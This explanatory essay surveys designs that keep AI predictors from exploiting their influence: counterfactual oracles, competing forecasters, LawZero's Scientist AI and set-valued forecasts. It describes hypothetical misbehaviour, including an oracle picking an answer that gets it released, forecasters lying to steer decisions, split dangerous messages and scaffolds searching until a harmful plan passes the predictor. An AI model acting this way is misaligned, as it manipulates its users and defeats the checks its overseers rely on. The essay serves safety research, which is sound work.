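In 2016 Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be more useful and more intelligent than tools. Tools are less useful, he argued, partly because they have to wait for people. If human approval accounts for half the delay in each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. People may also stop adding anything. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

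The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more if it can choose its actions. A program that only studied a collection of random robot-arm movements could hardly learn to grip, because the collection might include no successful grip. A program that controls the arm can learn to grip by trying the most promising movement, observing the result and improving on it. Gwern adds that an agent can always act like a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting doesn't help.

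The prediction about usefulness has held up well in programming, where tests give feedback quickly and with little effort. Composer edits files and runs commands instead of only suggesting code. Its users still oversee it, but Jackson and colleagues expect a shift in the direction Gwern expected, with future agents working in the background and returning to the user every few hours or less often.

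The prediction about intelligence has a more mixed record. Today's agents first gained much of their general ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing experiments or being rewarded for acting. Gwern later added a remark on how well GPT-3, a text predictor, could imitate agents. One explanation is that people had already run experiments, tried recipes and written down what happened.

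Gwern also defines action broadly. The essay's examples include *attention*, a method modern language models use to select which parts of their input to process. By that standard, GPT-3 was already acting, but only on its own calculations, which is much less than carrying out its conclusions.

The argument about learning is stronger in situations that human records don't cover. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, explored positions that had never appeared in those games, and improved from professional to superhuman play.

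## Designs that keep consequences from reaching the predictor

AlphaGo learned from the results of its own games, and some designers of safe predictors want to prevent that kind of feedback. They accept that people will read a forecast and act on it, but they try to keep what happens afterwards from affecting the predictor's score or training. If they succeed, the system should remain a tool however capable it becomes, because its scoring and training will never have favoured an answer for the effects that answer had. Karnofsky's planner, which treated its data as fixed, was an early sketch of this idea. Later designs differ considerably in which feedback they block.

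### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and always gives the answer that will earn it the most reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it, and that it would then get the maximum reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can still earn reward after people have read its answer will give an answer that gets it released.

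Switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer would remove this incentive, along with any incentive to answer correctly. The *counterfactual oracle* solves the problem with a lottery. Most of the time, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, switch it off, and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer against it. The reward is

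R = I × S(F, o),

where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity in question, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since only erasures pay, the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by persuading its readers, because they see the answer only when the reward is already fixed at zero.

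Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on cases where the forecast was erased, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not on published forecasts. If a company would have made 6 without a published forecast, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

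Because of the erasure, an answer cannot affect its own score by influencing readers. If investors changed their behavior so that a high forecast lowered profits, the network would still answer 6. By the causal test, it is therefore not an agent with respect to its readers, although it aims at accuracy.

This safeguard has practical drawbacks. If the system erases one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only one question in 100. The automatic process must also be able to check the answer. An oracle can usefully forecast whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors still test the treatment when the forecast is hidden. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

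Heitzig has a more basic objection to asking a predictor only counterfactual questions, a proposal attributed to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, among others. These questions assume that nobody will learn the answer, but anyone who asks one intends to read the answer, so the assumption is false from the start. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes the wrong situation. This objection is fair when an investor wants to know what a company will earn and reads a forecast of 6. But sometimes people need to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. A town may ask whether the river will flood if no forecast prompts anyone to act, then build a wall because of the answer. The answer is still useful even though the wall makes it false.

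Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, does describe the world in which people read the answer. It picks from a short list of answers that its operators consider harmless, such as yes and no. The feedback loop remains, but it can carry very little information. Even a short answer can be self-fulfilling, as when an oracle names the share that will rise most and investors buy it, so Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where this can happen. They also warn against splitting a question with 1,024 possible answers between two oracles that supply 5 bits each, unless someone can check the first half before asking for the second, because each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message.

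### Forecasters in competition

Forecasts usually affect outcomes through the decisions of whoever reads them. A decision maker can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision, so that no forecast has to account for how the reader will respond to it. But the forecaster can then use these forecasts to influence which decision the reader takes.

Hudson repeats an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm, in which one action has a 50 per cent chance of a good outcome and another has 25 per cent. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If it reports honestly, the decision maker takes the better action and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it reports only 20 per cent for the better action, the decision maker takes the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.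 The decision maker doesn't discover the lie because it never takes the better action. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and give each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Suppose one forecaster again reports 20 per cent for the better action while the other honestly reports 50. The decision maker still takes that action, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.22 less than the honest one. If both report 20 per cent, either could gain 0.22 by reporting honestly. A forecaster could get the decision maker to take the worse action by exaggerating its chances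 to 90 per cent, but would then score about 1.19 less than an honest rival.

A forecaster no longer gains by making the outcome easier to predict, because doing so raises its rivals' scores as well. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no forecaster could do better by changing only its own, the decision maker takes the best action and every forecast for that action is honest. The forecasters also have no reason to lie about the actions not taken, though they might do so. A second theorem shows that, among rules that treat all forecasters alike, all actions alike and all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. Hudson concludes that such incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

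In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately trained models so that they could gain from influencing the decision. Without competition, the models became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took. Their accuracy about actions in general improved at first and then fell, and the benefit to the decision maker soon levelled off. When the models competed under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept improving, and so did the decisions.

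The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves relaxing this assumption to later work. The gap is important because honest forecasters with different information will make different mistakes, and a decision maker who trusts the most favourable forecast will tend to choose an action that somebody has overestimated. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecaster can still influence which dish the professor chooses by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal.

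The feedback loop remains when forecasters compete, because the decision maker still acts on their forecasts and the results still determine their scores. Competition removes any advantage in using the loop, but a company could easily restore that advantage by keeping whichever pair of forecasters had the best combined accuracy.

### The Scientist AI predictor

The counterfactual oracle and Hudson's forecasters both pursue a score, and their designers try to make that pursuit harmless. The Scientist AI is an attempt to train a predictor that doesn't pursue anything. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as depending on what a system can do, how goal-directed it is, and how intelligent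 it is. LawZero hopes to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the technical case, starting with the training data. A model that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate the goals people express in it. The proposed system would therefore label almost every text as something that a particular source said at a particular time. For example, a company's claim that its product is safe would enter the data only as a record that the company made the claim (Lu and Bengio, 2026, *AI Safety*). The predictor would have to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would count as facts.

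The predictor learns from these records to estimate a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement is true given the data and a broad set of initial assumptions. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers depend only on the data and those assumptions, and not on the answers' consequences, though an honest predictor can still be wrong.

The main safeguard is *consequence-invariant training*, in which the effects of deploying a predictor's outputs never reward, penalise or select that predictor. This applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice among saved versions. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it has no run-time loop of its own. Its data set stays fixed during training, which prevents a retraining loop within a single run. Developers compare versions only on that data, which prevents a selection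 loop like the one that made Krueger and colleagues' learners exploit their influence. The predictor can still learn about consequences. Training may penalise it for misjudging a warning's effects, but not for giving a warning that turned out badly.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically, by asking whether training would treat predictors differently if equally likely futures were swapped. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a number line, one step at a time, and the predictor announces the probability that the next step will be to the right. Any probability it announces between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true probability. The predictor could therefore keep the marker near 5 by announcing 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. Every forecast would be accurate, but the predictor would be controlling the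 marker's position as a thermostat controls temperature.

The mirror image of this world, with left and right exchanged, was equally likely at the start. A predictor that treats the two worlds alike and announces 0.75 at −3 must announce 0.25 at +3. It can't push the marker to the right in both places, so it can't steer toward 5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer toward 0, because that behaviour is the same in both worlds. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every imperfect predictor it produces, and they admit that the symmetry is hard to test from outside.

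### Answers as interventions

A predictor may have to forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose it considers announcing a 90 per cent chance of a bank run. If it treated the announcement as evidence, it might infer that the bank's accounts were already in bad shape. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat the announcement as an intervention, as though someone had set the number by hand. The announcement can then change the predictor's forecast of what depositors will do but not its beliefs about the bank's past.

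They suggest teaching this partly with small artificial cases in which a forecast does affect the outcome. This addresses Hubinger and colleagues' worry that a predictor trained only on historical data has no examples of how to treat its own influence.

On the ticket site, announcing *p* makes a concert sell out with probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*. Such a predictor would estimate that the probability of selling out is 0.45 if the site announces 0.3, and 0.6 if it announces 0.6. Given the data, each estimate has a single correct value, so the predictor itself never has to choose among self-consistent forecasts.

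The *scaffold*, the ordinary code around the predictor, makes that choice. It searches for a number that the predictor would still give after accounting for the number's release. If there are several, the scaffold must choose by explicit, human-audited criteria, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the earlier example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, where 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 were all self-consistent, the scaffold would presumably choose 0.1. If no number qualifies, it can release the one that comes closest. A *guardrail* then uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold.

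The scaffold does select outputs for their effects, so it is an agent in the sense used in the tool debate. Bengio and colleagues intend this, because they want any agency the system has to be in code that people can read.

### A bound made of two factors

Since training only approaches the ideal posterior, Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They count a predictor as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a fixed limit. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow *loss bands*, so that the predictors in each band are about equally far from the ideal. At every step of training,

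P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies a band's fraction of dangerous predictors. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines because it just averages over the bands. The hard part is showing that the two factors are small.

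For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 bad replies to each. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

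Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a small R_shell does seem to require something like independence. A single error, such as treating flattery as always harmless, could lead a predictor to approve all 10,000 replies. If 1 per cent of the predictors in a band made that error, the fraction would be 1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues grant that a systematic error that happened to favour the harm would be dangerous, but they expect most such errors to conflict with other evidence and so increase the loss. That is plausible for flattery, since people have written a great deal about it, but less plausible for a kind of harm that nobody has seen.

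Consequence-invariant training is the reason to expect a small C_bad. Training that rewarded influence would select for influential predictors, and C_bad could be very large. Without that reward, training can concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident, if a feature it favours happens to accompany danger. This argument supports the assumption but isn't a step in the proof. The same inequality would hold for a chatbot trained to collect hearts, provided that C_bad was finite, but the product might be greater than 1, in which case it would rule nothing out. In practice, nobody can compute either factor directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a low estimate of R_shell, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

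The safety case also depends on the ideal posterior being safe when used with the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so small risks can add up across answers. If each of 500 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent, and the increases compounded, odds of one in 10,000 would rise to about one in 70. The initial assumptions and the data must also be neutral, because someone could in principle choose them so that an honest posterior led to harm.

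The argument doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse an accurate predictor, questions designed to fool the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues also don't rule out that the network could contain beliefs that are never put into words, though they argue that a hidden goal could do serious harm only through the coordinated errors they expect to be rare. They specify what the labelling of claims and facts must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. In November 2026 Be Giant described the system as still being built, so for now the case rests on reasoning about its design.

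### Three numbers for one founder

Heitzig supports the general approach but objects to having the system choose among self-consistent forecasts. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would each prove correct if announced, although 0.8 is unstable. Heitzig argues that whichever number the system picks, it makes a decision about the founder's world on grounds that she didn't give in her question.

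An audited rule makes that decision visible, but someone still has to make it. Choosing the forecast with the lowest predicted harm would favour 0.9 if the specified harm was the company's failure, but might favour 0.1 if it was investors losing their savings.

Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead of one. It isn't enough for the result of announcing the set to fall somewhere inside it. The full range from 0 to 1 always meets that condition and is useless, while the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet it too, so the system would have to choose after all. Heitzig's stronger condition starts from the fact that readers may narrow an answer down and act on part of it. The set *C* should therefore contain exactly the probabilities that could result from announcing some part of it:

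C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the probability of success if the system announces C′. The parts include the empty set, which stands for giving no answer. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that this equation has a smallest solution, and the system reports that one.

In Heitzig's example, the startup would succeed with probability 0.4 if the system gave no answer, so the set must contain 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would lower the probability to 0.31, so the set must also contain 0.31. Announcing 0.31 would lower it to 0.23, and so on down toward 0.1. The smallest such set is the interval from the forecast that stays correct once announced, here 0.1, to the no-answer baseline of 0.4, provided three conditions hold. The system may report only intervals, a higher forecast never lowers the probability, and announcing a range never moves the probability outside the span that announcing the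 single numbers in it would produce. Without these restrictions, the smallest set can have gaps. When Heitzig assumed that a vague answer also unsettles the founder, the set ran from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered points above that.

Heitzig wants to leave the system nothing to choose while keeping the answer's influence, since people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced. But the rule still has consequences. The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 omits 0.8 and 0.9, although either would have been correct if announced. With a baseline of 0.85, the founder would instead have heard 0.85 to 0.9. Heitzig also describes a wider set that includes every self-consistent forecast, here 0.1 to 0.9, and leaves open which version is better. Somebody therefore still has to choose a rule, but they can do so before anyone knows which startups it will affect. That gives a system much less room to favour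 particular outcomes than choosing a number case by case. The drawback is vagueness, since a founder can't do much with a forecast of 0.1 to 0.9.

The table applies these designs to the ticket site, where a concert sells out with probability 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast. In the last row, the forecaster exploits its influence to minimise its squared error, as in the earlier example.

| Design | Announcement | Chance of selling out afterwards |
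|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Scientist AI predictor with its scaffold | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Heitzig's interval | 0.3 to 0.6 | Between 0.45 and 0.6 |
| Forecaster that exploits its influence | 1.0 | 0.8 |

### Whether the loop is only longer

Even with these designs, the consequences of one predictor's answers can reach a later predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record what happened after those answers and include it in the data for a later training run, which restores a retraining loop between one predictor and the next. They reply that the later predictor treats those events as evidence to explain and gets no reward for what an earlier one caused. The ticket site example supports their reply, since refitting its forecast led to 0.6 rather than the better-scoring 1.0.

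Treating answers as interventions should also help in cases like the newspaper's bank run, because the data would include both the forecast and the run, and the next predictor could learn that the forecast contributed to the run. However, the data cover only what followed the forecasts that the system released. Heitzig notes, about the set-valued design, that how to estimate the effects of forecasts it did not release is an open question.

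The counterfactual oracle has a similar gap, because people read most of its earlier answers, and those answers affect the world in which the next erasure takes place. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore need each task to be a separate episode, so that the oracle does not optimize for its score on later tasks.

Developers can also create a feedback loop through selection, even if they train every predictor correctly. A company might train several predictors and keep the one that did best in use. Bengio and colleagues rule this out too, because they don't allow deployment outcomes to influence the selection of future predictors. Taken literally, that rule would forbid a company from abandoning a design on the grounds that it had hurt people, and it is hard to imagine a responsible company complying.

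A little selection may not matter much, though. Suppose a company trains 1,000 predictors independently and keeps one, chosen by any rule. It can end up with a dangerous predictor only if at least one of the 1,000 is dangerous, so the risk is at most 1,000 times the risk for a single predictor. If dangerous predictors are nearly as rare as Bengio and colleagues hope, the added risk is negligible. This limit doesn't hold when each generation of predictors is developed from the survivors of the last, because small tendencies can then accumulate. An industry that keeps copying its most successful products is closer to this repeated selection than to a single choice among 1,000.

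Feedback can return most directly through the people or programs that use the predictor. Lu and Bengio give the example of a scaffold that proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt a service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding code compares those estimates with safety thresholds before allowing the patch. If the scaffold then reads the results and proposes another patch, it closes the run-time feedback loop, and the whole system pursues a goal. Bengio and colleagues accept this and explicitly allow an agent to use the predictor. Their guarantees concern goals that arise inside the predictor. They can fairly argue that a goal written in code is easier to inspect than one hidden in a network's weights.

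But a scaffold that searches for acceptable plans can also find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. If the scaffold submits 1,000 different harmful plans and the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the predictor approves at least one. The search then selects a plan because of the predictor's mistake, even though training never rewarded the predictor for making it. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial questions and the safety of agentic scaffolds to later work.

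Lu and Bengio would combine the predictor with other safeguards, including independent verifiers, limits on what the scaffold can access, and human approval for some decisions. If a second check also missed one harmful plan in 1,000, independently of the first, the chance that any of the 1,000 plans passed both would fall to about 0.1 per cent. A scaffold that learned from each rejection could have a considerably higher chance of getting a harmful plan past both checks.
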